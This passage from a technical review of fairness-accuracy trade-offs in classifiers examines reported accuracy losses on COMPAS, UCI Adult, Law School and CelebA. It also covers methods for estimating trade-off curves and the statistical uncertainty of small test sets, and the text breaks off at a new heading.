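The last column gives the accuracy loss as a share of the baseline's lead over always guessing the same class. On UCI Adult, for example, always predicting a low income is 75.2% accurate and the baseline is 10 points better, so losing 1.69 points removes 17% of the lead. By this measure, the same loss of accuracy is much more serious on UCI Adult than on CelebA.

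Chai and colleagues report averages of only three runs. The standard deviation of accuracy between runs ranges from 0.3 to 1.5 points, about as large as many of the losses. Besides its doubtful record count for UCI Adult, the paper has an inconsistency in its COMPAS results. A second table lists an accuracy of 64.67% for a COMPAS classifier with the same equalized odds gap of 1.04 points. If that accuracy is correct, the loss on COMPAS is 0.9 points rather than 1.7.

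The weaker methods in the same study lost more accuracy and left larger gaps. One, following Hardt and colleagues, overturns some yes-or-no predictions at random after training. It lost 3.2 points of accuracy on COMPAS, 3.0 on UCI Adult and 3.1 on CelebA, and left equalized odds gaps of about 10 to 12 points. In theory this method leaves no gap, but it uses the training data to select which predictions to overturn, and the error rates there differ from those on the test set. Two methods that retrain the last layer on selected or rebalanced records did better, losing 1.0 to 2.0 points of accuracy and leaving gaps of 3 to 7 points.

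Closing a gap on one fairness measure may widen it on another. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) tested existing fairness methods on COMPAS, UCI Adult and two banking datasets, and found that they mostly moved unfairness from one measure to another without reducing the total. More accurate models had less total unfairness. A small accuracy loss in the table therefore applies to closing one particular gap, and is weak evidence about the others.

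### COMPAS

COMPAS is the hardest of the four datasets to predict. Always predicting no re-arrest is about 53% accurate, and the baseline reaches only 65.58%. Many defendants must have a probability of re-arrest close to one half, so changing their predictions adds very few errors.

The earlier formula, in which closing the gap by one point lowers accuracy by p_A(2η − 1) points, gives a rough estimate of how likely the defendants whose predictions changed were to be re-arrested. Chai and colleagues closed the demographic parity gap by 21.6 points and lost 1.34 points of accuracy, or about 0.06 per point of the gap. Black defendants are about 60% of the data, so p_A is 0.6. If all the changed predictions were for Black defendants, a loss of 0.06 would mean that the typical defendant among them had about a 55% chance of re-arrest (η ≈ 0.55).

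Closing the gap by 21.6 points reduces accuracy only slightly but changes many predictions. Even if every change were among white defendants, the smaller group, about 9% of all defendants would receive a different prediction. The loss of accuracy is small because the original predictions for these people were correct only slightly more than half the time.

Other studies of COMPAS found similar losses. When Langenberg and colleagues reweighted the training records, accuracy fell from 67.5% to 65.5%. The demographic parity gap went from 26.1 points in favour of white defendants to 4.3 points in favour of Black defendants. They call this a 116% improvement, but the size of the gap shrank by 84%. The method overshot because its weights are fixed, so the user cannot adjust them to stop at zero.

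Farayola, Tal and colleagues (2025), in *A fairness-focused approach to recidivism prediction*, tried 26 methods and combinations of methods, with ten repetitions each. Their baseline was 68% accurate and had a demographic parity gap of 25 points. All 26 alternatives were between 64% and 68% accurate. The best combination had three steps:

1. Change the feature values so that they reveal less about race.
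2. Train with an adversary.
3. Change the predictions closest to the cut-off in favour of the disadvantaged group.

It reduced the gap to 3.0 points without lowering accuracy, at least to the nearest percentage point.

Used alone, the first step, changing the feature values, widened the gap to 28.4 points, and the third, changing predictions near the cut-off, widened it to 27.0. It is not clear why these steps help in combination. Oddly, adding reweighting to three of the two-step combinations changed none of the printed digits, either on COMPAS or on a second dataset from Catalonia. The later steps may have ignored the weights, in which case there were fewer than 26 different methods.

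### UCI Adult

Demographic parity lowers accuracy more on UCI Adult than on COMPAS because Adult is easier to predict and its groups' base rates are further apart. Chai and colleagues lost about 0.10 points of accuracy for each point of the gap they closed on Adult, compared with 0.06 on COMPAS.

*FFB* (Han, Chi and colleagues, 2023), a large benchmark of fairness-aware training, reports a baseline demographic parity gap of 16.67 points, with women receiving positive predictions at about a third of the rate for men. These figures imply that roughly 25% of men and 8% of women received positive predictions. If the total number of positive predictions stayed the same, equal rates would be about 19% for both.

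But only 11.4% of women in the data have a high income, so the classifier would have to wrongly predict a high income for at least 8% of all women. Among men, 31.2% have a high income, so it would have to wrongly predict a low income for at least 12% of all men. Together, these forced errors affect more than 10% of the dataset. The extra loss can still be as small as 1.5 points because the baseline already misclassifies nearly 15% of people, and many of the forced errors replace mistakes the classifier would have made anyway.

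Equalized odds is expensive for a different reason. The baseline of Han and colleagues had an equal opportunity gap of 7.9 points and, if their equalized odds figure is a sum, a false-positive gap of about 6.2. Both rates are normally lower for women. Suppose the classifier closes both gaps by making more positive predictions about women:

- Finding another 7.9% of the high-earning women, who are 3.7% of all records, raises accuracy by 0.3 points.
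- Giving a false positive to another 6.2% of the other women, who are 28.8% of all records, lowers it by 1.8 points.

The net loss is 1.5 points, close to the 1.7 that Chai and colleagues measured. Almost all of the loss comes from the false positives, because there are nearly eight times as many low-earning women as high-earning ones.

The choice of method matters more on UCI Adult than on COMPAS. G-STAR, which only adjusts thresholds, lost 3.0 points of accuracy for either kind of gap. FOC, which also changes only how scores are used after training, reached a demographic parity gap of 3.2 points with an accuracy of 83.25%, within half a point of the best result. G-STAR's poor result is therefore probably due more to the method itself, or to noise in its three runs, than to adjusting scores after training. It does not necessarily contradict Cruz and Hardt, who found threshold adjustment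 hard to beat on similar data.

### Law School

Accuracy is close to useless for judging fairness on Law School because nearly everyone passes. The baseline of Langenberg and colleagues is 95.2% accurate. Its balanced accuracy is only 56.6%, where a constant guess would get 50%. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the share of passing students the model gets right and the share of failing students it gets right. Combined with the F1-score of 97.5%, these figures imply that about 95% of the students in this version of the data pass, and that the model identifies only about one in seven of those who fail. (The usual pass rate for this dataset is 89%. The higher rate suggests that they count students who passed on a later attempt, although their variable list says "first try".)

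The baseline's gap is small for the same reason. The model predicts failure for only about 1% of all students. Non-white students are 16% of the dataset, so a 6.1-point gap between them and white students also amounts to about 1% of all students. Nearly all the students it predicts will fail must therefore be non-white.

Reweighting reduced this gap to 0.5 points and lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. Predicting a pass for every student would remove the gap completely and lower accuracy by only about 0.4 points, so a classifier with no predictive value would also look like a very good compromise.

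Accuracy changes just as little when the harm runs in the other direction. At the usual base rates, non-white students who pass make up about 11.5% of the dataset. A classifier that wrongly predicted failure for one in ten of them would lose only 1.1 points of accuracy, even though those students might miss out on a place or a scholarship.

The gap is much larger when the model is tuned to find the students who fail. Langenberg and colleagues also tuned their model for balanced accuracy, which rose to 81.3%. Ordinary accuracy fell to 79.3%, and the demographic parity gap widened from 6.1 points to 41.0. A law school that wanted to offer extra teaching to students at risk would need something like this second model, and would then face the larger gap.

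They also report that reweighting the training records raised balanced accuracy from 56.6% to 73.1%, but it is doubtful that fairness training made the model so much better at finding failures. When they reweighted the test records too, balanced accuracy was 53.5%. They attribute the difference to the way they split the data, but that can hardly account for almost 20 points.

More recent results are hard to compare with these. *FairAgent* (2025), a system in which language-model agents build the classifier, uses records of about 27,000 students and limits the demographic parity or equalized odds gap to 5 points. It reports much smaller gaps with good accuracy, but good accuracy is easy to achieve on this dataset. *Individual Fairness In Strategic Classification* (2026) uses 18,692 students and reports F1-scores, which are informative only if the rare outcome is the positive label. If passing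 is the positive label and 95% of students pass, a model that always predicts a pass has an F1-score of about 97%. The share of failing students that the model identifies in each group would be more informative.

### CelebA

The accuracy lost by closing the gap on CelebA depends heavily on the attribute being predicted. When Han and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three attributes, the demographic parity gap between women and men was 52.4 points for "attractive", 33.9 for wavy hair and 14.1 for smiling. Closing the gap for smiling requires much less change to the predictions, because women and men smile at more similar rates. The choice of groups also matters, as the gap for wavy hair was only 10.3 points between younger and older people.

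These figures cast doubt on the small loss of accuracy that Chai and colleagues report for "attractive". Their baseline's demographic parity gap is 18.6 points, about a third of the gap Han and colleagues found, and Liu and colleagues also found a gap of more than 50 points. A better network cannot explain the difference, because even a perfect classifier would have a gap of about 40 points, the difference between the two groups' base rates.

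The final result is also hard to believe. By the base-rate bound, a gap of 2.9 points requires the error rates for women and men to add up to at least 37 points, or about 18.5% each if they are equal. The retrained classifier has an overall error rate of 18.8%. Unless its errors fell mostly on men, it could reach that gap only if nearly all its mistakes about women were false negatives and nearly all its mistakes about men were false positives. Real networks make both kinds of mistake about both groups. The test images or labels in this study probably differ from those in the others, and the accuracy lost by enforcing demographic parity on "attractive" is probably well above 1.5 points.

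The 13-point loss that Liu and colleagues measured is probably too high, because their training had become unstable. The equalized odds result does not conflict with the base-rate bound, but it starts from a gap of 26.4 points, which is much smaller than usual. Han and colleagues started from a gap of 70.8 points.

Blond men appear in only about 0.9% of CelebA images, so a network predicting blond hair can miss all of them and lose less than one point of accuracy. The ordinary network of Jung and colleagues was 95.53% accurate, with an equalized odds gap of 47.1 points, measured as the larger of the differences between men and women in true positive rate and false positive rate. Reweighting roughly halved the gap, to 24.2 points, and lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. Their own method reduced the gap to 13.2 points but lowered accuracy by 2.45 points. Most of those extra errors must be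 on images of other people, because there are too few blond men to account for them.

Part of that loss comes from how the researchers chose their method's settings. They minimised how often the network's answer changed when they edited the sex of the person in a photograph, rather than the equalized odds gap. They considered only settings that kept at least 98% of the ordinary network's accuracy, which allows a loss of nearly two points. They also published results for weaker settings, the weakest of which had an accuracy of 94.13% and a gap of 14.8 points. The setting used for the main result is another point less accurate, and its gap is 1.6 points narrower, which is not much more than the variation between runs. A reader who saw only the main result would overestimate how much accuracy is lost in reaching a gap of about 14 points.

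The best result for blond hair still leaves a gap of 13.2 points, at least four times as large as the one Chai and colleagues report for "attractive". Their figure of 3.04 points is the sum of two differences, so the larger difference is at most 3.04.

### Counterfactual fairness on CelebA

Jung and colleagues mainly studied whether a network that ignores sex in each photograph also treats men and women equally as groups. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person's prediction stay the same if only their sex changes. Earlier studies of tabular data had found that counterfactual fairness also led to group fairness.

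The researchers used an image generator to change the person's apparent sex in 720 test photographs. The edits altered features such as beards, jawlines and hairlines and were meant to leave everything else unchanged. Five annotators checked the results, and 230 pairs of original and edited photographs passed. The ordinary network's prediction of blond hair changed in 10.3% of those pairs.

One existing method, counterfactual pairing, penalises any difference between the network's outputs for the two versions of a photograph. It cut the share of changed answers to 2.5%, but accuracy fell by 1.4 points and there was no sign of a reduction in the equalized odds gap. The gap rose from 47.1 points to 51.0, which is within the variation between runs.

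Their explanation is hair length. Women in the photographs have long hair more often than men do, but a beard does not cause short hair, so the edits leave hair length unchanged. A network that can no longer use beards and jawlines can still use hair length as a clue to sex, and sex as a clue to blond hair, since most of the blond people in CelebA are women. It therefore still has difficulty recognising short-haired blond men as blond.

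To test this, the researchers lengthened or shortened the hair in 160 photographs. The ordinary network's predictions changed in 15.3% of cases, compared with 20.4% for the network trained with counterfactual pairing, so the pairing had increased its reliance on hair length. The researchers also prove that the equalized odds gap of a counterfactually fair classifier cannot exceed a measure of how much its predictions can change when only a correlated feature such as hair length changes. A classifier that relies on hair length can therefore have a large gap, but won't necessarily have one.

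Their remedy trains a second network to imitate the ordinary one. For each pair of photographs, the ordinary network produces two lists of features, and the second network learns to produce their average for both photographs. Averaging removes much of the effect of sex, while imitation keeps the second network from depending on hair length more than the ordinary one does. The second network's predictions differed in 4.4% of the sex-edited pairs and 10.9% of the hair-edited pairs, and its gap was the 13.2 points given above.

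It is less clear how much methods designed for group fairness affect counterfactual fairness. Reweighting nearly halved the share of changed answers on CelebA, from 10.3% to 5.5%, but left it at about 18% on the researchers' second set of face photographs. The researchers write that such methods have little effect on counterfactual fairness, which matches only the second result.

The new method's effect on accuracy also depends on who is in the test set. Blond men are far more common in the edited photographs than in CelebA itself, because the researchers started with equal numbers of blond and non-blond people and most of the surviving edits turned women into men. On the edited photographs, the new method was 90.1% accurate and the ordinary network 77.2%, a gain of about 13 points, whereas on the usual test set the new method was 2.5 points less accurate. The gap on the edited photographs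 was larger with the new method, at 21.9 points compared with 15.9, but 230 photographs are too few for much confidence in either figure.

### What earlier benchmarks found

Han and colleagues built their benchmark because earlier studies also disagreed, reporting very different accuracies for the same ordinary datasets. Figures for UCI Adult differed by up to 17 percentage points, far more than the accuracy lost with any fairness method in the table. The benchmark uses fixed preprocessing and covers 45,079 experiments on 14 datasets, including COMPAS, UCI Adult and CelebA but not Law School.

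Fairness gaps were much less stable than accuracy. Across ten baseline runs on COMPAS with different data splits, the standard deviation was 1.1 points for accuracy and 6.7 points for the equalized odds gap, which averaged 29 points. The gap also fluctuated more than accuracy during training on both tabular and image data, so the result can depend on when training stops. The recommended approach is to lower the learning rate in steps and stop once it is very small.

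The best method overall was a penalty called HSIC (the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion), which grows when people with similar scores tend to belong to the same group. It worked well on tabular data and less well on images. Raising the strength setting reliably shrank the gap for most methods, but not for adversarial training, which gave erratic results. The overall ranking combines datasets after dividing each result by the baseline's, so it doesn't show which method closes the gap with the least loss of accuracy on COMPAS or UCI Adult.

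Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study on Improving the Fairness of Image Classification Models*, compared 13 methods on three image datasets and found that no method was consistently best, because the rankings changed with the dataset and the sensitive attribute. On average, methods that change the training data worked best and methods applied after training worked worst. This is weak evidence against threshold adjustment, because methods applied after training an image classifier often alter the image instead of the decision threshold.

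Defrance, Buyl and De Bie (2024), in *ABCFair*, argue that looking for the best method on each dataset is a mistake to begin with, because methods solve different problems. They identify four differences:

- **Stage.** Some methods change the data, some the training and some the predictions, and they need the sensitive attribute at different times.
- **Groups.** Some methods can handle only two groups. Law School papers that compare white with non-white students put Black, Hispanic and Asian students together, which can hide a large gap for one of them.
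- **Fairness measure.** A method that can target the measure in the test has an advantage over one that can't.
- **Output.** Some methods equalise the scores and others the final decisions.

Their benchmark covers ten methods and seven fairness measures. It uses school and census data, but none of the four datasets in this report. It also measures gaps differently, by dividing each group's rate by the overall rate. The lender in the earlier example approves 50% of group A, 14% of group B and 41% of everyone. Group B's rate is 66% below the overall rate, so the gap is 0.66. If the lender halved approvals in both groups, the ordinary demographic parity gap would fall from 36 points to 18, but this gap would stay at 0.66.

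## How the trade-off curve is estimated and how uncertain it is

The accuracy losses in the previous section belong to particular training methods. A better method might lose less, so these results do not show how much accuracy a smaller gap has to cost. The trade-off curve would show it, if anyone knew the curve. Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, define it like this:

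G(ψ) = the minimum of gap(h) over all classifiers h in H with accuracy(h) ≥ ψ

H is the class of models considered, such as all logistic regressions or all networks of a certain design. G(0.84) is the smallest group gap among classifiers in H that are at least 84% accurate. Raising the required accuracy ψ can only remove classifiers, so the smallest gap either stays the same or grows.

This definition uses the accuracy and the gap for the whole population the data came from. Researchers can test a classifier only on a sample and can search only some of the classifiers in H, so any estimate of the curve contains error from both the sampling and the incomplete search.

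### What the labels, the data and the network allow

The curve depends on which classifiers H includes. Dehdashtian and colleagues distinguish a limit set by the labels from a stricter limit set by the data. A particular network design sets a third limit.

The limit set by the labels assumes a classifier that knows everyone's true label and group. Such a classifier loses accuracy only under demographic parity, and it loses the least by changing predictions only in the smaller group to close the gap in positive prediction rates. On UCI Adult, women are 32.5% of the records and the base rates differ by 19.9 points, so closing the gap lowers accuracy by 0.325 × 19.9 = 6.5 points, to 93.5%. The same calculation gives 94.7% on COMPAS and 96.8% on Law School. Ordinary classifiers reach only about 85% on UCI Adult, 66% on COMPAS and 91% on Law School, so this limit hardly constrains them.

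The data limit accuracy more than the labels alone do, because the features rarely determine the label. Two defendants with the same age and criminal record may have different outcomes, and no classifier that uses only those features can tell them apart. Restricting the classifier to one network design can limit accuracy further, since that design may be unable to represent the best rule. A claim that fairness doesn't reduce accuracy can therefore be true when only the labels are considered, but false once the data or the network design is taken into account.

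### U-FaTE and a thousand image models

Dehdashtian and colleagues estimate the first two limits with a method called U-FaTE (Utility-Fairness Trade-Off Estimator). For the limit set by the data, it works as follows:

1. An image network turns each photograph into a list of features.
2. An encoder converts the features into a new representation, chosen to maximise (1 − λ) × (dependence on the label) − λ × (dependence on the sensitive attribute).
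3. A small network learns to predict the label from this representation, which gives one accuracy and one gap.
4. The program repeats this for values of λ from 0 to almost 1.

For equalized odds, Dehdashtian and colleagues measure the second dependence among people with the same label. The measure captures non-linear relationships. For given features, the best encoder has an exact solution, which makes training more stable than with an adversary. To estimate the limit set by the labels, they also give the network the label and the sensitive attribute as inputs.

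U-FaTE was tested on census data and on CelebA, where the task was to predict "high cheekbones" for four groups defined by sex and age. For equalized odds, the label curve was almost flat at 100% accuracy. The data curve fell from roughly 80% accuracy where a large gap was allowed to roughly 60% where the gap had to be small. Other studies lost only one or two points. The different attribute and the larger number of groups may explain some of this difference. U-FaTE also removes information about sex and age from the whole representation, which is a stricter requirement than equalising the final predictions.

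Dehdashtian and colleagues then compared these curves with more than 1,000 existing image models. Over 900 were supervised models, which had been trained on labelled images, and the researchers trained a logistic regression on each one's features. The other 100 or so were "zero-shot" models, which match a photograph to a written description without any training on the task. On CelebA, the zero-shot models were inaccurate and far from the data curve. The best supervised models reached the curve, but only at its unfair end, with equalized odds gaps above 11 points and demographic parity gaps above 20. This is unsurprising, because the comparison used them without any fairness objective. The researchers also conclude that the more accurate supervised models were fairer, but they report a positive correlation between accuracy and the gap, which would mean the opposite.

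On FairFace, a set of face photographs labelled by race, sex and age, some models did better than the data curve. Dehdashtian and colleagues attribute this to the extra images these models had learned from. The curve could also be too low, since they concede that U-FaTE is not guaranteed to find the best classifier and that its estimates are probably suboptimal. However, they estimated the curves on all the images, without holding any back for testing, which tends to raise the curves because networks usually do better on images they have trained on. The sizes of these two errors are unknown, so the curves are only a rough guide.

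### A ceiling from four rates

Chai and colleagues estimate the limit for one network design with very little training. Their program searches directly for the four rates that determine accuracy and the gaps, the true-positive and true-negative rates of each group:

- It maximises overall accuracy while keeping the gap at or below a chosen limit ε.
- Each rate must be between 0 and 1.
- Overall accuracy cannot exceed the baseline classifier's.
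- Each group's accuracy cannot exceed the best the network achieved for that group, whether it trained on everyone or on that group alone.

This problem is convex, so any solution that small changes cannot improve is also the best overall, and a computer can find it almost instantly. Solving the problem for many values of ε gives the curve. The almost flat equalized odds curve described earlier comes from solving this problem, as does the inference that the conflict with accuracy is not inherent.

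The lender from the earlier sections shows what is wrong with this inference. Its classifier is 80% accurate for group A and 86% for group B, and the base rates are 50% and 20%. A shared true-positive rate of 70% and true-negative rate of 90% would give exactly the same accuracies:

Group A: 0.5 × 70% + 0.5 × 90% = 80%

Group B: 0.2 × 70% + 0.8 × 90% = 86%

The program would therefore report that equalized odds causes no loss of accuracy. But this lender loses 1.5 points, because no mixture of its strict and loose cut-offs gives 70% and 90%.

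A flat curve is easy to get because the program can choose two shared rates and has to match only two group accuracies. When the base rates differ enough, some pair of rates usually matches both. If the base rates were equal, shared rates would give both groups the same accuracy, and the curve would fall whenever one group was easier to predict. The program can therefore find a conflict when the base rates are equal and none when they are far apart, regardless of the ROC curves.

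The falling curve for demographic parity is harder to explain. Suppose a COMPAS classifier has these rates:

| | Base rate | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Positive predictions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black defendants | 52.3% | 60.8% | 29.1% | 45.7% | 65.6% |
| White defendants | 39.1% | 64.5% | 33.7% | 45.7% | 65.6% |

It has no demographic parity gap and the same accuracy as the baseline of Chai and colleagues. If the baseline is about equally accurate for both groups, these rates meet every condition of the program, so the curve should be flat here too. The same is true for UCI Adult, where the two groups' error rates add up to more than the difference in base rates. But Chai and colleagues report a noticeable fall in accuracy, so their code may include a condition that the paper leaves out. Demographic parity does conflict with accuracy, for the reasons given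 earlier, but the contrast between these two curves is poor evidence of that conflict.

Even a correct version of this curve would be only an upper bound, ruling out classifiers above the line without showing that any classifier reaches it. Chai and colleagues' own retraining method lost 1.1 to 1.7 points of accuracy and still left a small equalized odds gap. This does not prove that accuracy and fairness conflict, since a better method might lose less. Chai and colleagues are right about the limit set by the labels, but they have not shown that the conflict disappears for a real network with real features.

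### A ceiling that falls

Zhong and Tandon (2024), in *Intrinsic Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoffs under Equalized Odds*, derive a different upper bound, which applies to any classifier and does fall as the gap shrinks. Let d be the largest difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates that any rule can achieve in a group. It measures how well the features separate positive from negative cases. With no equalized odds gap, both groups have the same two rates, so the difference between them cannot exceed the smaller group's d, meaning the lower of the two values. If α is the overall base rate and is at most one half, then:

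accuracy ≤ (1 − α) + α × (lower value of d)

Allowing a gap raises the bound in proportion to the gap. Zhong and Tandon compared white people with everyone else on three datasets and used the larger of the two rate differences as the gap:

| Dataset | Ceiling with no gap | With a 5-point gap | With no limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 69.5% | 72.3% | 80.1% |
| UCI Adult | 89.0% | 90.9% | 91.4% |
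| Law School (4,862 records) | 72.4% | 74.3% | 81.4% |

The Law School figures come from unusual data, in which only 52% of the labels are positive.

The 10.6-point fall on COMPAS cannot be right. Zhong and Tandon estimate d at 31 points for white defendants, 34 for other defendants, and 55 for all defendants together. The combined figure can exceed both group figures only if group membership itself helps to predict the label. White defendants are about 30% of the people who were re-arrested and 37% of the rest, so group membership can add at most about 7 points. Given the two group estimates, the combined figure can therefore be at most about 40 points, which lowers the ceiling without a fairness limit to about 73% and the fall to about 4 points. The estimates come from small neural networks, which in theory can only underestimate d, so the ceilings with no gap could also be too low.

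These ceilings are consistent with the flat curve of Chai and colleagues. Their baseline classifiers are less accurate than even the ceilings for zero gap, so closing the gap without losing accuracy would not exceed the bound.

Results from FACT, an older estimator that starts from a trained classifier's error rates, show how much such curves depend on the details. Chai and colleagues found that several methods did better than FACT's curve, while Taufiq and colleagues found that no method they tried reached it on UCI Adult. The two papers fitted FACT differently, but it is not a dependable standard, because its curve was too low in one study and too high in the other.

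### One network for every penalty strength

Taufiq and colleagues instead build the curve from a classifier they have trained. They use an existing technique called You Only Train Once (YOTO) to train one network that takes the penalty strength λ as an extra input, whereas the usual method trains dozens of networks with different values of λ. For each batch of training records, they draw a random λ between one millionth and 10. Two small side networks convert λ into a multiplier and a shift, which the main network applies to its internal features. After training, the user can set λ to any value and immediately get a different classifier. Across their experiments, training this network took about 105 minutes, compared with about 100 minutes for each of 40 separate networks.

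On UCI Adult and COMPAS, however, the main model is a logistic regression, and λ only rescales and shifts its final score in the same way for everyone. As long as the multiplier is positive, this does not change how people rank, so it is equivalent to moving a single cut-off that all groups share. Such a model may perform much worse than the best logistic regression for a given λ. In Sakata and Fukuchi's comparison, described earlier, YOTO also had the worst trade-off on all four datasets, although Taufiq and colleagues found that it performed about as well as the best methods.

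Their confidence intervals partly make up for this. Suppose the network has an accuracy of 84% and a gap of 8 points on held-out data, with margins of error of 2 and 3 points. Its true accuracy is then probably at least 82% and its true gap at most 11 points. So the smallest possible gap at 82% accuracy is at most 11 points, because this network achieves that. If each limit has a 2.5% chance of being wrong, both are right with at least 95% probability. This upper limit on the curve is valid even if the network is badly trained, but it is then less informative.

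The lower limit is much less certain. The same network's true gap is probably at least 5 points, but some other classifier might have a smaller one. Taufiq and colleagues therefore subtract Δ, the difference between the network's gap and the smallest possible gap at that accuracy. Δ is unknown, so they estimate it by training two more networks separately and lowering the limit until neither beats it. This changed only 2 of their 12 curves. They also prove that Δ shrinks as the training data grows, assuming that training finds the fairest classifier on that data among those that are accurate enough. In a simulation where they could calculate the true curve, all their intervals contained it.

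On COMPAS with equalized odds, 80% of the separately trained networks fell below the lower limit, in the region the method treats as unlikely to be achievable. Using five extra networks to estimate Δ did not change this figure, but calculating the intervals another way gave 10%. It is safer to treat the lower limit as an informed guess.

The method also needs group labels for the held-out data. The researchers tested it with labels for only 50 people and predicted labels for a few thousand others. When the predictions were less than 90% accurate, the intervals often missed the measured curve. The researchers corrected for this by using the 50 labeled people to estimate how much the predicted labels distort the gap, which made the intervals wider but more reliable.

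### How often existing methods fall short

The upper limit gives a test for other methods. If a classifier's gap is above it, some other classifier very probably has a smaller gap and at least the same accuracy. Taufiq and colleagues ran this test on UCI Adult, COMPAS, CelebA ("smiling") and a set of online comments, with three fairness measures:

| Method | Sub-optimal results | After allowing for the method's own sampling error |
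|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 45% | 20% |
| Threshold optimiser (RTO) | 35% | 23% |
| Reductions | 21% | 18% |
| Penalty on average scores | 14% | 11% |
| Penalty based on smoothed score distributions | 3% | 0% |

The second column is the better test, because a classifier can exceed the limit on held-out data by chance. Neither column shows by how much classifiers exceeded the limit, so many of the failures could be small.

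The averages also hide large differences between datasets. For adversarial training, none of the COMPAS results were sub-optimal, compared with 64% to 100% on UCI Adult, depending on the fairness measure. This is probably partly because COMPAS is small, so its intervals are wide and few results can fall outside them. For reductions, the figures were 17% to 30% on COMPAS and 83% to 90% on UCI Adult. The overall figure of 21% for reductions is hard to explain, because these results average about 55% and the detailed results include no others for it.

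RTO adjusts a trained classifier's predictions, much like threshold adjustment, and had a 35% failure rate, whereas Cruz and Hardt found that adjusting thresholds matched or beat every other method. The main difference is the starting model. On every census task, Cruz and Hardt adjusted a gradient-boosted model, and no version of logistic regression came close to their best trade-offs. Taufiq and colleagues applied RTO to a single standard classifier, which on UCI Adult and COMPAS was presumably a logistic regression, like their own model. Logistic regression often misses patterns that gradient boosting finds, and training it with a fairness penalty can then produce a ranking of people that no change of thresholds would.

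The two studies also use different adjustment methods, since RTO is a separate algorithm with its own approximations. On CelebA, 29% to 55% of the RTO results were sub-optimal, but Cruz and Hardt tested no images. The studies are compatible if we conclude only that thresholds are hard to improve on for tabular data with the best available scores, and that they often leave room for improvement with ordinary scores.

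### The margin of error on a test set

The simplest of the intervals that Taufiq and colleagues use comes from Hoeffding's inequality. For a test set of n people, the 95% margin of error on accuracy is:

margin = √(ln(2 / 0.05) / 2n) = √(1.84 / n)

They hold out 10% of each dataset. For COMPAS that is 617 people, so the margin is √(1.84 / 617) = 0.055, or 5.5 points. Hoeffding's inequality makes no assumption about the classifier's accuracy, which makes it cautious. The usual normal approximation uses the measured accuracy and gives a smaller margin:

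| Dataset | People in a 10% hold-out | Hoeffding margin | Normal approximation | Typical accuracy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 617 | 5.5 points | 3.7 points | 1.3 to 1.7 points |
| Law School | 2,080 | 3.0 points | 1.2 points | 0.2 points |
| UCI Adult | 4,884 | 1.9 points | 1.0 points | 1.5 to 1.7 points |
| CelebA | 20,260 | 1.0 points | 0.5 points | 1.1 to 1.5 points |

The losses are those from the previous section, with "attractive" as the label for CelebA. On COMPAS and Law School, they are much smaller than either margin. Taufiq and colleagues show the effect on COMPAS by testing one model on two random halves of 2,000 held-out people. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, the model looked clearly less fair on one half than on the other.

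Group gaps are even less certain, because they depend on small subsets. A 10% hold-out from UCI Adult contains about 167 high-earning women, so the Hoeffding margin on their true-positive rate is 10.5 points. The margin is 14 points for the roughly 92 non-white students who fail the bar in a Law School hold-out. A reported equalized odds gap of 2 or 3 points on such a test set could easily be several times larger in the population.

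The margins in the table apply to one classifier at a time. A comparison of two classifiers is more precise if both are tested on the same people, because most people get the same prediction from both and so don't affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose that fairness-aware training changes 62 of the 617 COMPAS predictions, and that the baseline was right about 36 of those people and wrong about 26. The new classifier then makes 10 more errors, so its accuracy is 1.6 points lower, with a 95% margin of about 2.5 points. If each classifier were tested on a different 617 people, the margin would be about 5.3 points.

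On UCI Adult, this is enough to establish that a typical loss in accuracy is real. If 5% of the predictions change and accuracy falls by 1.7 points, the margin of error on the loss is about 0.6 points. Researchers can get similar margins by bootstrapping, where they draw new test sets at random from the original one, with repeats, and recalculate the difference in accuracy each time. Both classifiers must be scored on the same redrawn sets, because subtracting separate intervals would give a wide interval even if the two classifiers were identical.

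Estimates on COMPAS are still imprecise. If a tenth of the predictions change, it takes about 1,700 test records to bring the margin of error on the accuracy loss down to 1.5 points. Chai and colleagues tested on 20% of their COMPAS data, or about 1,230 people, which gives a margin of 1.8 points for a single run, larger than either loss they measured. Averaging three runs narrows the margin somewhat if each uses a different test set, but a single run of that size could not rule out either no accuracy loss from closing the gap or a loss of 3 points.

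## Fairness gains that leave overall accuracy intact

A fairness gain is harmless overall if the new classifier meets two conditions:

gap(new classifier) < gap(baseline)

accuracy(new classifier) ≥ accuracy(baseline)

Both conditions refer to the whole population, so a test set can only give evidence that they hold. The definition also allows one group's accuracy to fall if gains for other groups keep total accuracy level.

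A fairness gain can leave overall accuracy intact only if another classifier is at least as accurate as the baseline. Such classifiers quite plausibly exist for real models, because training minimises a smooth loss instead of the number of errors, and it ends at one of many solutions that are about equally good.

### Many models with nearly the same loss

Models with similar overall performance often make different predictions about individuals, which statisticians call the Rashomon effect. Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova (2021), in *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels*, search these models for the one with the smallest gap:

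minimise gap(f) subject to loss(f) ≤ ε

This reverses the reduction of Agarwal and colleagues, which minimises error subject to a limit on the gap between groups. A lender may find the reversed version easier to use, since it probably knows what default rate it can tolerate but not what gap is acceptable. The search uses the same kind of repeated reweighting and produces a random mixture of at most two models.

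Coston and colleagues used the method to audit the COMPAS tool. They considered logistic regressions based only on a defendant's age and number of prior offences, and set ε so that the training loss had to be within 1% of the tool's. The table shows how much higher the average score was for Black defendants than for white ones on held-out data, in percentage points:

| Defendants compared | Smallest difference | Largest difference | COMPAS tool |
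|---|---|---|---|
| All | −6.0 | 12.0 | 19.4 |
| Re-arrested | 4.9 | 12.5 | 15.6 |
| Not re-arrested | 4.4 | 11.7 | 17.4 |

Using the first column's model for two-thirds of decisions and the second column's for the rest brings the average difference among all defendants to zero while still meeting the limit on the loss. Among defendants with the same outcome, a difference of 4 to 5 points remains, so these models could not remove it without a higher loss.

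The audit is good evidence that the COMPAS tool's gap was larger than it had to be. It is weaker evidence about baseline classifiers, because the tool was not fitted to this dataset. A model fitted to this dataset might have a lower loss, and the range of gaps around that model would be narrower. The table also compares average scores, but a court's decisions depend on which scores exceed a cut-off.

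Even when a single model is the most accurate, the gap between groups can be narrowed somewhat, because the first reductions lower accuracy only slightly. The test sets may be too small to detect this loss.

### Changing the weights of individual records

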